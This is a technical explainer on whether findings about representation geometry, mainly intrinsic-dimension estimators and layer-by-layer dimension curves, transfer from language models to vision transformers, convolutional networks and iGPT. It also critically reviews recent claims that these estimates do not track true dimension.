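# Whether findings about representation geometry in language models hold in vision models

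## What would it mean for a geometric finding to carry over from text to images?

A neural network turns each input into new vectors, which are long lists of numbers, at every layer. Each vector gives the coordinates of a point, so a thousand inputs make a cloud of a thousand points. Representation geometry is the study of these clouds, including how many dimensions they fill, whether they form clumps, and whether a few extreme values dominate them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use the shape of the clouds as evidence of what a model has learned and at which layer.

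Much of this work concerns language models, and the results may not hold for image models. Some findings, though, were made in image models first. Neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer vectors gather at their class averages, first appeared in image classifiers. So did the layer-by-layer curve of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) measured this curve across a range of image networks.

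### From an input to layers of vectors

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token in a learned table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers with identical structure, a design called the transformer. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens, a small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the layer adds the results to its input. The number of vectors and their length stay the same throughout the stack. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined five models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. Both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token sentence becomes a table of 20 by 4,096 at every layer. After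 the last layer, the model converts a token's vector into one score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applies almost the same architecture to images. It cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches of 768 pixel values each. The model adds one more learned vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. Each vector can attend to all the others, so the class token can gather information from every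 patch, and the model predicts the label from the class token's final vector. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), nine patches and a class token go in, and ten vectors come out.

Convolutional networks are older and have no tokens. They slide small filters over the image, and each layer produces a feature map, which is a grid of positions with a vector at each. The best-known family is ResNet, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. In the 50-layer version, the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers each to 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 each. The network then averages over the 49 positions and computes a score for each class. The total output per layer therefore falls from 802,816 numbers in the first grid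 to 100,352 in the last, whereas in a transformer it would stay the same.

### What the models learn to do

The same architecture can be trained on quite different tasks. These are the main ones, with the models that appear most often in work on geometry.

| Training objective | What the model learns to do | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Predict each token from those before it | Pythia, Llama | iGPT, AIM |
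| Masked parts | Fill in hidden tokens or patches from the rest | BERT | MAE, BEiT |
| Class labels | Name the category of the whole input | | ResNet, ViT |
| Self-distillation | Match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another altered view of the same image | | DINOv2 |
| Image-text matching | Place a picture and its caption close together, and mismatched pairs far apart | CLIP's text half | CLIP's image half |

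iGPT is the closest relative of a language model among these. It treats an image as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 512 colours and predicts the next one, as Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, describe. AIM does something similar with whole patches.

Llama and ResNet differ in data, objective and architecture, so a difference in their geometry can't be attributed to any one of these. Fewer things vary at once in a comparison within a row of the table, or in one down the image column with the architecture held roughly fixed. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) makes the second kind of comparison. It compares ViT, BEiT, DINOv2, MAE and AIM, all image transformers, to see whether the objective explains patterns that might otherwise be attributed to the modality. These models still differ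 in size and training data, so the control is only partial.

### What counts as a point

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to decide which vector stands for an input. This choice sounds clerical, but it can reverse a result.

Studies of causal language models usually represent a sequence by the vector of its last token. Cheng and colleagues explain that this is the only token whose vector can contain information about the whole sequence, and the only one the model decodes to predict what comes next. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also uses the last token. The common alternative is to average the vectors of all tokens, as Valeriani and colleagues did for iGPT. With a vision transformer, researchers can use the class token or the average over patches.

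For convolutional networks, Ansuini and colleagues flattened each layer's activations into one vector, with up to 802,816 numbers in VGG-16, an older classifier. One could instead average the feature map over positions, as *Network In Network* (2013) proposed for the end of a classifier. Averaging discards the information about where things are that flattening keeps. Two photographs of the same dog, one with the dog on the left and one with it on the right, may therefore be far apart under flattening and close together under averaging, even though the network's activations are the same whichever method is used.

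*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) describes choosing which representation to use as a data point as relatively straightforward for vision models, because each image has one representation per layer, and sees a real choice only for language models. This is true of convolutional networks if one always takes the whole layer, but vision transformers offer much the same options as text models. The published dimension curve for iGPT, for example, is based on averages, even though the model's causal attention would have allowed using the last token. That curve therefore differs from the last-token curves of Llama or Pythia in the kind of point used as well as the kind of data.

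All these options yield one vector per input, so they produce a dataset cloud, in which each point is a different text or image. The alternative is a token cloud, which contains all the token vectors of a single input at one layer. The dataset cloud reflects differences between inputs, and the token cloud those within one input. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of a thousand plain walls, each painted a single colour. The patches within each photograph are alike, so its token cloud is nearly a point, apart from any spread added by position information. The colour varies across photographs, and since a colour has three coordinates, the dataset cloud would start out with about three dimensions. If the thousand pictures were instead copies of one busy street scene, the dataset cloud would be a single point, but the token cloud of each picture would be large.

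Real models show the same split. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, took 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each and shuffled the tokens in blocks, from large blocks down to single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension of the token cloud peaked in the early to middle layers, and in the text they shuffled in stages, the peak rose at each stage. Cheng and colleagues had found the opposite for dataset clouds, which they built from the last tokens of thousands of 20-token sequences. When those sequences came from shuffled text, the dimension stayed low throughout the network.

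The two experiments used different texts and lengths, which might have explained why their results conflicted. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore made both kinds of cloud from the same collection of texts, in the same model, and still found that shuffling raised the dimension of token clouds but lowered that of dataset clouds. They put typical values at around 40 for dataset clouds and around 10 for token clouds. Their explanation is less convincing than the result, because they argue that shared meaning lowers the dimension among tokens within a coherent text, but that less shared meaning lowers it among the last tokens of shuffled texts. Cheng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that without sense to process, the network never builds the rich representation that separates one text from another. A vision researcher who shuffles the patches of many images and then compares their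 class tokens has built a dataset cloud, and should not expect the dimension to rise as it does in token clouds.

### Where text and images fail to correspond

Next-token prediction formally resembles image classification because both end in a softmax over a list of options. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, and lists the ways it departs from the conditions under which neural collapse normally appears.

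The most obvious difference is the number of classes. Neural collapse requires the class averages to be equally spaced, which is possible only if there is at most one more class than the vectors have coordinates. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, but their vectors have at most a few thousand coordinates. ImageNet has only 1,000 classes, yet some vision models also exceed the limit. The 34-layer ResNet ends in vectors of 512 coordinates and the base-size ViT in vectors of 768, both too short for 1,000 equally spaced classes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained some of their models on 21,000 classes.

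Image classes are also more balanced than tokens. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class. In TinyStories, the collection of synthetic children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a token has 16,000 examples on average with a standard deviation of over 32,000, because a few tokens are very common and most are rare. A text can also have more than one correct continuation. More than half of the TinyStories sequences open with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in only three-quarters of those, so no amount of training will bring the error to zero. Most language models also go through their data a few times at most, whereas the ResNet schedule of up to 600,000 steps of 256 images comes to about 120 passes over ImageNet.

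The inputs also differ. Text comes from a discrete vocabulary, so two occurrences of the same word piece have the same vector before any context comes in, and a cloud of last tokens at the bottom of the network contains many coinciding points. Image patches are usually continuous, and two patches almost never match exactly. iGPT is an exception among image models because its inputs are discrete, drawn from a palette of 512 colours.

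Text is also a sequence, while an image is a two-dimensional grid. Convolutional networks have the grid built into every layer, but a vision transformer has to learn during training which patches are neighbours. Some measures depend on order, such as the curvature used by Skean and colleagues, which is the average angle by which the path through a text's token vectors turns from one step to the next. The same formula works on a list of patches, but some of the turning would then come from the order chosen for listing them. In an image 14 patches wide, listed row by row, patch 14 is at the right edge and patch 15 is at the left edge of the row below.

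### Three strengths of transfer

"The finding holds in vision models" can mean several things, and the same ambiguity arises when comparing two language models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five respects in which a mechanism might recur: what it does, where it sits, when in training it appears, how it connects to other parts, and what region of the weights or activations it occupies. To test this, he tracked attention heads (separate units within the attention step) that look at the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia with nine random starting points each. The heads appeared at about the same time in nearly all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. Since even models this similar can agree in one respect and differ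 in another, we should not expect a yes-or-no answer for text and images.

A geometric finding can carry over from text to images at three levels. The weakest is transfer of the measure, which means that researchers can compute the quantity in both kinds of model and it describes the same thing in both. Intrinsic dimension easily meets this standard as long as the point clouds match, but it is doubtful that curvature does. The next level is transfer of the pattern, where the quantity also behaves similarly, for instance by rising and then falling across the layers. Similar patterns can still have different causes. Layer size changes through a convolutional network, so researchers have to rule it out as an explanation there, but it cannot explain the pattern in a transformer. The strongest level is transfer of the cause, where the same process produces the pattern in both kinds of model and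 the pattern has the same relation to what the model has learned.

The difference matters most to someone who wants to use a finding. Viswanathan and colleagues found that the model predicts next tokens less well in texts with higher-dimensional token clouds. They suggest this is because the last-layer vectors map linearly onto the next-token scores, and in a simplified case the uncertainty of the prediction grows with the logarithm of the dimension of those scores. They then trained a simple classifier on the dimension at each layer to flag malicious prompts before the model answers. It was right 90 to 94 per cent of the time on three datasets, compared with 53 to 80 per cent for Llama Guard, a language model built for such screening.

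The argument that ties dimension to uncertainty in text does not apply to a ViT classifier, because the classifier predicts the label from the class token alone and predicts nothing from its patch vectors. The same measurements are easy to compute from the patches, and the curve might even resemble the one for text. A warning system copied from the text case might still work, but there would be no reason to expect it to. The argument applies to iGPT much as it does to text, because iGPT predicts one of 512 colours at each position.

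## How is the dimension of a representation measured, and can the numbers be trusted?

The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension need only the distances between points, so researchers can use the same code for text and image representations. But Schulte and Rügamer argue that the number these estimators produce isn't a dimension in either text or vision models. If they are right, researchers need to reinterpret every published curve of dimension across layers.

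### Reading dimension off two distances

The common estimators all rely on how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius around the point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in a d-dimensional space.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduces an estimator called TwoNN, which uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data have constant density near the point, then given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The probability that it lies within a smaller distance r₂/m is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, (1/m)ᵈ, where d is the intrinsic dimension. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds m with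 probability m⁻ᵈ, which is a Pareto law with exponent d. This formula doesn't depend on the value of the density, so the density only needs to be roughly constant as far as the second neighbour.

Under this law the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/d. With N points, the estimate is therefore

d ≈ N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N)

Facco and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios, which gives the same estimate in large samples, and discarded the largest tenth of the ratios. Discarding them can change the estimate considerably. For 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. For a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 in both cases.

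Suppose every point in a cloud has its nearest neighbour at distance 10 and its second nearest at 11. (Real ratios vary from point to point, but the arithmetic is the same.) The ratio is 1.1, its logarithm is 0.0953, and the estimated dimension is the reciprocal of that logarithm, about 10.5. If the next layer of the network doubles all distances, to 20 and 22, the estimate stays at 10.5 because the ratio doesn't change. If the layer instead adds 10 to both distances, giving 20 and 21, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate rises to about 20.5.

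The estimated dimension can change even if the underlying surface does not. For example, a long thread crumpled into a box is still one-dimensional. But if we sample points sparsely along it, most of them will have their nearest neighbours on other parts of the thread, in all directions, and the estimate will be close to three.

### Using more neighbours

TwoNN is the smallest case of an older method. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, asked which dimension would make the distances to a point's first k neighbours most probable. Writing Tⱼ for the distance to the j-th neighbour, the answer is

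d ≈ [ (1/(k − 1)) × (log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)) ]⁻¹

With k = 2, only log(T₂/T₁) is left, which is the log of the TwoNN ratio at one point. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates from all the points. Researchers now usually use MacKay and Ghahramani's correction, which averages the inverses of the estimates and then inverts that average. For k = 2, this gives the TwoNN formula above.

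Levina and Bickel tried their method on 698 pictures of an artificial face that varied in lighting and in two angles of view. The estimated dimension was 4.3. They thought this was reasonable even though only three conditions varied, because a flat picture of a turning head needs more than one basic view. Such results are reassuring, but the pictures varied in only a few ways, and the method works best when the dimension is low.

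*The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduced another extension, Gride, which is the usual choice for language models. Gride also uses one ratio of distances per point, but to more distant neighbours, typically the k-th and the 2k-th. With k = 1, it is the same as TwoNN. As in TwoNN, given the distance to the farther neighbour, the 2k − 1 nearer ones are scattered evenly through the ball of that radius, which determines the distribution of the distance to the k-th. The best-fitting d has no simple formula, but it is easy to find numerically because the likelihood has a single peak.

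Using farther neighbours helps when the data are noisy. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral, which has one dimension, and added noise in all three coordinates. TwoNN estimated the dimension at 2.99, because at short range the noise spreads the points in every direction. Gride's estimate was 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 with the 750th and 1,500th.

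We shouldn't make too much of that last figure, because in another of their experiments, on evenly filled cubes, estimates fell towards 1 whatever the true dimension as the neighbourhoods approached the size of the whole sample. An estimate that stays the same over a range of scales is better evidence of a real dimension. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) computes Gride over a range of k, in one example from 1 to 4,096, and picks a value where the estimate stays flat.

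### Counting directions instead

Matrix-based entropy ignores neighbours altogether. To compute it, put the vectors of a cloud into a table Z with one row per point and multiply the table by its own transpose. The result, ZZᵀ, is called the Gram matrix. Its eigenvalues measure how much of the cloud's extent lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to one like probabilities, and the entropy is

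S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Skean and colleagues mostly use this version, which belongs to a family with an adjustable parameter. The exponential of S is easier to picture because it can be read as a count of directions. It equals 10 if ten directions have equal shares and 1 if a single direction has the entire share.

The effective rank, a closely related measure from Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007), applies the same formula to the singular values of Z, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues, and then takes the exponential. The result is always at least the exponential of S, although Skean and colleagues state as a theorem that it is at most the exponential of S. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75, but the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the exponential of S is only 1.38. The published proof assumes that the singular values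 and their squares both add up to one, which is possible only if all but one of them are zero. The error does not affect any measured entropy, but it matters when converting one measure into the other.

Subtracting the average vector first does affect the measurements. Schulte and Rügamer subtract it, whereas the definition in Skean and colleagues uses the vectors as they are. Suppose a cloud varies equally in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and its centre lies 10 units from the origin along one of them. With the average subtracted, the count of directions is 10. If the average is left in, the direction of the offset accounts for 92 per cent of the total and the count drops to 1.6. Models whose vectors all point in similar directions will therefore appear much more compressed when the average is not subtracted.

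Unlike the neighbour-based estimates, the entropy count is also linear and global. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle locates each point, but they vary equally along two directions, so the entropy count is 2. A one-dimensional curve that winds through a hundred directions could have an entropy count near 100.

The two kinds of measure can also differ on a cloud with no curvature. Levina and Bickel stretched a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud along one axis by increasing the correlation between its coordinates. Their estimate stayed at about 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. The entropy count starts falling at once and is down to 3.4 at a correlation of 0.5.

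### Schulte and Rügamer's case against the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer tested two estimators, TwoNN and maximum likelihood, on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from balls of known dimension, repeating the test 20 times for each dimension. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew steeply with the true dimension. The estimates barely changed when they placed a 50-dimensional ball in larger and larger spaces, which gave the vectors more entries but left the true dimension the same.

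The shortfall arises because, in high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are hardly ever close to it. For a point at the centre of a ball holding 5,000 others, the nearest neighbour is typically about 1 per cent of the radius away in two dimensions, 43 per cent in ten and 92 per cent in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, an estimator that assumes even density out to the second neighbour therefore assumes it almost to the edge of the ball. Levina and Bickel had already described this bias as common to all dimension estimators, but expected it to do little harm because most interesting data would have few dimensions.

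*A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tries to remove the bias by calibration, learning the relation between neighbour ratios and dimension from Gaussian samples of known dimension. Levina and Bickel had rejected calibration because the bias depends on how the data are distributed. The newer paper claims that its calibration constants depend only on sample size.

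Schulte and Rügamer's main argument is that dimension estimates don't reliably show even where dimension rises or falls across layers. Many researchers treat each estimate as a lower bound and look only at these changes, which would work if the estimates' only flaw were being too low.

It uses a strict definition of dimension, called pointwise dimension. This is the logarithm of the share of the data within a distance r of a point, divided by the logarithm of r, in the limit as r shrinks to zero. A layer is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than some fixed factor L. Such a layer sends every input within r of a point to within Lr of that point's output, so the ball of radius Lr around the output holds at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around the input. As r shrinks, L becomes negligible on the logarithmic scale, so the layer can't raise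 the dimension, though it can lower it, for example by flattening a sheet into a line.

Linear and convolutional layers are Lipschitz, and so are the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation. The true dimension should therefore stay the same or fall from each layer to the next. But the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers, and of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The estimates therefore do not track even the direction in which the true dimension changes.

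If the photographs lie on a separate surface for each class, mixing classes might distort the estimate. Schulte and Rügamer checked this by measuring the seven largest ImageNet classes one at a time, and the curves still rose. The theorem also holds for separate surfaces, because pointwise dimension depends only on what is close to a point.

### What makes the curves rise

Every estimator here uses ratios of neighbour distances, so Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances themselves. In the early layers of the language models, the distance to the 64th neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the first. Adding the same amount to both distances brings their ratio closer to one, as when 10 and 11 become 20 and 21, and this raises the estimate. In later layers, the farther neighbours move away slightly faster than the nearer ones, and the estimate falls a little.

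Schulte and Rügamer then asked what drives the distances between neighbours. In language models it cannot be the number of entries in each vector, which is the same at every layer. The average cosine similarity between texts hardly changes with depth either, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors do move farther from the origin as the neighbour distances grow. The researchers suggest that the model moves each text's last token into its own area of the space as it adds the context that distinguishes that text from others.

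The same expansion appears in three vision transformers: a standard ViT and two sizes of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. It does not appear in the convolutional networks, where distances from the origin tend to fall with depth, which Schulte and Rügamer attribute to the layers having fewer and fewer numbers. Neighbour distances in these networks still change by similar amounts, so the ratios change too, but a steady expansion can't be the reason. On this evidence, the cause of the rise depends more on the architecture than on whether the input is text or images.

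Expansion is also only a partial explanation, because scaling a cloud evenly multiplies all distances by the same factor and leaves the estimate unchanged. The vectors have to move apart in different directions. Suppose a layer adds a new component of fixed length to each vector, at right angles to all the original vectors and to the other new components. All squared distances then increase by the same amount. If that amount is 300, distances of 10 and 11 become 20 and 20.5, and the estimate rises from 10.5 to about 39. Such a layer would also spread the variation over many more directions and so raise the entropy.

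This fits their last finding, that entropy and estimated dimension have very similar curves. Both rise early and fall later in the three language models, and they also resemble each other in the vision transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the dimension curves are better understood as showing how evenly the variation is spread over linear directions. The evidence for this is a visual match between curves drawn on separate vertical axes, which is weaker than the theorem. The circle example shows that the two quantities can differ, so their close match in these trained networks may not hold in others.

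### Does the theorem reach the measurements?

The proof covers the standard form of attention because Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to bounded sets of inputs, on which attention is Lipschitz. As they acknowledge in an appendix, it is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The restriction excludes little, since pixel values have a fixed range and a language model's token vectors come from a finite table.

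They also list operations that make sudden jumps, such as the top-k gating that mixture-of-experts models use to send each token to a few of many sub-networks. This exception is not serious either, because such a gate divides the inputs into finitely many regions, with a Lipschitz function on each, and the dimension of a finite union of sets is no higher than that of its highest-dimensional part.

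The main difficulty is that the theorem describes the limit as r shrinks to zero, while every estimate uses neighbours at some finite distance. A sheet one unit long, one unit wide and a thousandth of a unit thick has three dimensions, but 10,000 points scattered through it will give an estimate of about two, because the points are much farther apart than the sheet is thick. A layer that stretches the thickness by a factor of 1,000 is Lipschitz and turns the sheet into a cube. The estimate then correctly rises to three, even though the true dimension hasn't changed.

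Facco and colleagues wanted an estimator that counts only the directions in which the data vary significantly. They gave the example of a large molecule, whose N atoms can in principle move in 3N directions, although forces between the atoms almost completely block most of these. With unlimited data an estimator should return 3N, which they called "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes". They considered it more useful to count the "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move by a significant amount. They also recommended checking how the estimate changes with sample size. For a plane of 50,000 points with slight noise in 20 other directions, samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct estimate of two. Larger samples gave higher estimates because the points were close enough together for the noise to affect the result.

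The theorem therefore shows that a rising curve cannot mean the data have come to occupy a surface of higher dimension. The curve could still mean that more directions vary noticeably at the scale of the spacing between sample points, which is close to what Schulte and Rügamer propose. But this interpretation counts against their suggested test for future estimators, that estimates should never rise from one layer to the next, because an estimator that passed could not detect the sheet turning into a cube.

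Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, and researchers still describe intrinsic dimension in the older terms. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (October 2026), for example, describes it as the number of "local degrees of freedom". The paper uses TwoNN curves to separate the shallow layers of a language model from the deeper ones. This use can still be valid despite the theorem, because it only requires the shape of the curves to be stable, and the paper finds the shape early in training and at two model sizes.

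An estimate of dimension means little unless we know the scale of the measurement. For TwoNN, the scale depends on the number of points. Schulte and Rügamer's text curves use 10,000 passages and average six Gride scales. Their convolutional curves come from TwoNN on sets of 500 images, and their vision transformer curves use 5,000 images. Valeriani and colleagues used 90,000 images for iGPT. We can cautiously compare the shapes of these curves, but their heights don't show whether text has more or fewer dimensions than images.

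### Do text representations have dimension zero?

Schulte and Rügamer also claim that the true dimension of a language model's representations is zero at every layer, which would separate text from images completely. A language model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so one could in principle list all possible prompts, and therefore all their representations at any layer. A set of points that one can list has dimension zero under the strict definition. If a prompt has nonzero probability, a ball of any radius r around its vector contains at least that share of the data. As r shrinks to zero, the logarithm of the share inside the ball stays bounded while the logarithm of r goes to minus infinity, so their ratio goes to zero.

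They hold that this does not carry over to images. One picture can change smoothly into another because light varies continuously, whereas nothing lies between two word pieces. They regard the rounding of brightness to a fixed set of values as a technical approximation, not a property of what the image shows.

A vision transformer accepts any pixel values, including those halfway between two photographs, and the halfway image is often one that a camera could have taken. A language model's layers would also accept a vector halfway between those of two words, but no text would produce that vector. The token vectors could still lie on something like a smooth surface, and researchers have tested this directly.

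But the proof requires only that the inputs can be listed, which is as true of digital images as of text. It doesn't use smoothness. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images is enormous but finite. The representations of the images that a network actually processes therefore have dimension zero as well. Text and images differ in this respect only if "the data" means the continuous scenes behind the photographs, and no one has measured a set of those scenes.

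iGPT makes the problem plain. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the company made its own 9-bit palette for the model, which gives the 512 colours, and trained at resolutions as low as 32 by 32 pixels. Each colour is a token with its own learned vector, as each word piece is in a language model. The proof therefore covers iGPT without any change, and its representations have dimension zero. Yet its inputs are photographs, so by the argument from continuous light they should count as continuous. The two criteria give opposite answers for the same model. The line that the proof draws is between inputs from a finite list and inputs from a continuum, and this is not the line between text and images.

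TwoNN still gives iGPT dimensions above 20, because a very fine grid of points is indistinguishable from a continuous cloud at the spacing of any real sample. This result is no more contradictory than the three-dimensional sheet measuring as two-dimensional.

Because the vocabulary is finite, many last-token vectors coincide at the very bottom of a language model. The nearest neighbour of such a point is at distance zero, so the TwoNN ratio is undefined. Researchers have to either remove the duplicates or start the curve at a later layer.

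## Does intrinsic dimension rise and fall across the layers in both?

Estimated intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across the layers of trained image classifiers, image models that predict pixels, and language models, but not across those of untrained models. However, the peak comes at different depths, the last layers behave differently, and researchers disagree about whether a model has extracted the meaning of an input by the peak or only after it. Even if the estimates do not track true dimension, as some argue, we can still compare the shapes of the curves.

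### Image classifiers

Ansuini and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five ResNets). They took 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories, applied TwoNN to one category at a time and averaged the seven estimates at each layer. The dimension rose to a peak or plateau and then declined to its lowest value at the output, a shape they called a hunchback. The curves were nearly the same for networks of very different sizes when plotted against relative depth, which is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. In the VGG and ResNet models, the dimension peaked between 100 and 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4.

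The changing size of the layers does not explain this curve. In VGG-16, the dimension kept rising after the layers had begun to shrink, and with random weights the curve was nearly flat. Training raised the dimension in the middle of the network and lowered it at the end. This effect did not show up in a linear measure. Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the data vary along them) needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance, and the count followed much the same curve in trained and untrained networks.

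Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, using about 2,000 images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) had earlier reported 19 for a ResNet. Ansuini and colleagues thought values of this order were natural because ten yes-or-no coordinates can label 1,024 classes. This is only a rule of thumb, since any number of classes can be placed around a circle in two dimensions so that a straight line separates each one from the rest.

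Networks with a lower final dimension classified better. The correlation between final dimension and top-5 error (how often the right class is missing from the network's top five predictions) was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. But there were only five ResNets, and the deeper ones had both lower error and lower dimension, so depth could explain both.

Ansuini and colleagues provide better evidence that the final fall reflects learning. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels. The network memorised every label, but the intrinsic dimension grew through the second half of the network instead of falling. The fall therefore seems to require classes that the network can learn to recognise.

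The initial rise may occur because early layers remove a few dominant features that are irrelevant to the class, such as brightness. With the ordinary digits and correct labels, the small network had no initial rise. The researchers then brightened each image uniformly by a random amount, which stretched the cloud along a single direction and lowered the dimension at the input from about 13 to about 3. The network still classified about 98 per cent of the digits correctly, but its dimension now rose and then fell across the layers, as in the large networks. Photographs also vary in brightness and contrast, so removing such features may explain part of the rise in ImageNet classifiers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) similarly argues that a cloud greatly stretched along one coordinate will measure as one-dimensional until the network shrinks that coordinate. In that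 paper's convolutional networks, which were trained on artificial data, the dimension fell all the way from the first layer to the last.

In image classifiers, the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension across layers is much better established than its value at the peak. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension in four pretrained convolutional networks using TwoNN, maximum likelihood and their own method, and all three gave a similar rise and fall. Their method compares the distances and angles between neighbours with those in simulated point clouds of known dimension. When they also required the average angle to match the simulations, the estimates at the peak fell by 100 to 214 dimensions.

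### A model that predicts pixels

iGPT shares the next-token objective of language models, so it is a closer comparison than a classifier. Valeriani and colleagues chose 300 ImageNet classes with 300 images each, passed all 90,000 images through three sizes of iGPT, and averaged the token vectors of each image at every layer. They estimated the dimension with TwoNN on random quarters of the data. They also computed the label overlap, which is the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours that belong to its class. With 300 equally common classes, neighbours picked at random would match about 0.3 per cent of the time.

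| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 76 million | 455 million | 1.4 billion |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 |
| Dimension at the first peak | about 25 | 28 | 32 |
| Highest label overlap | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

In the medium and large models, the dimension fell after the first peak to a minimum of about 22, at a relative depth of about 0.4. It then rose to a second, lower peak near the end and finished close to its value at the input. The label overlap was highest at the minimum. Valeriani and colleagues compare the model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. On this account, the first half of iGPT extracts the picture's content, and the second half recovers the detail needed to predict pixels.

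The small model fits this account less well. Its curve had a single hump and no second peak, yet its label overlap was also highest at about 0.4 of its depth. Class information can therefore be concentrated at that depth without a dip in the curve, and looking for a dip would not find the small model's best layer.

Valeriani and colleagues also note that the minimum of 22 lies within the range Ansuini and colleagues found at the end of classifiers, and they take this as a sign that both kinds of model reach a similar description of the images. This is weak evidence, because the two estimates come from different numbers of images and different kinds of vector, and even in the largest iGPT only about a third of an image's neighbours share its class.

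The researchers name three things besides the model's processing that could affect the iGPT curve. The first is brightness, as in the digit experiment. The second is resolution, since shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of its texture before the model processes it. The larger models also received larger images, so resolution may partly explain why the peak grew from 25 to 32. The third is averaging over positions, which they tested by measuring a convolutional network on small photographs, using both whole layers and averages. Averaging lowered the estimates, most of all in the first block, where an average has only 16 coordinates and so can't have more than 16 dimensions. The curve rose and fell either way. Averaging may help explain why iGPT peaks at around 30 and classifiers at over 100, although Valeriani and colleagues point to the much longer vectors in classifiers.

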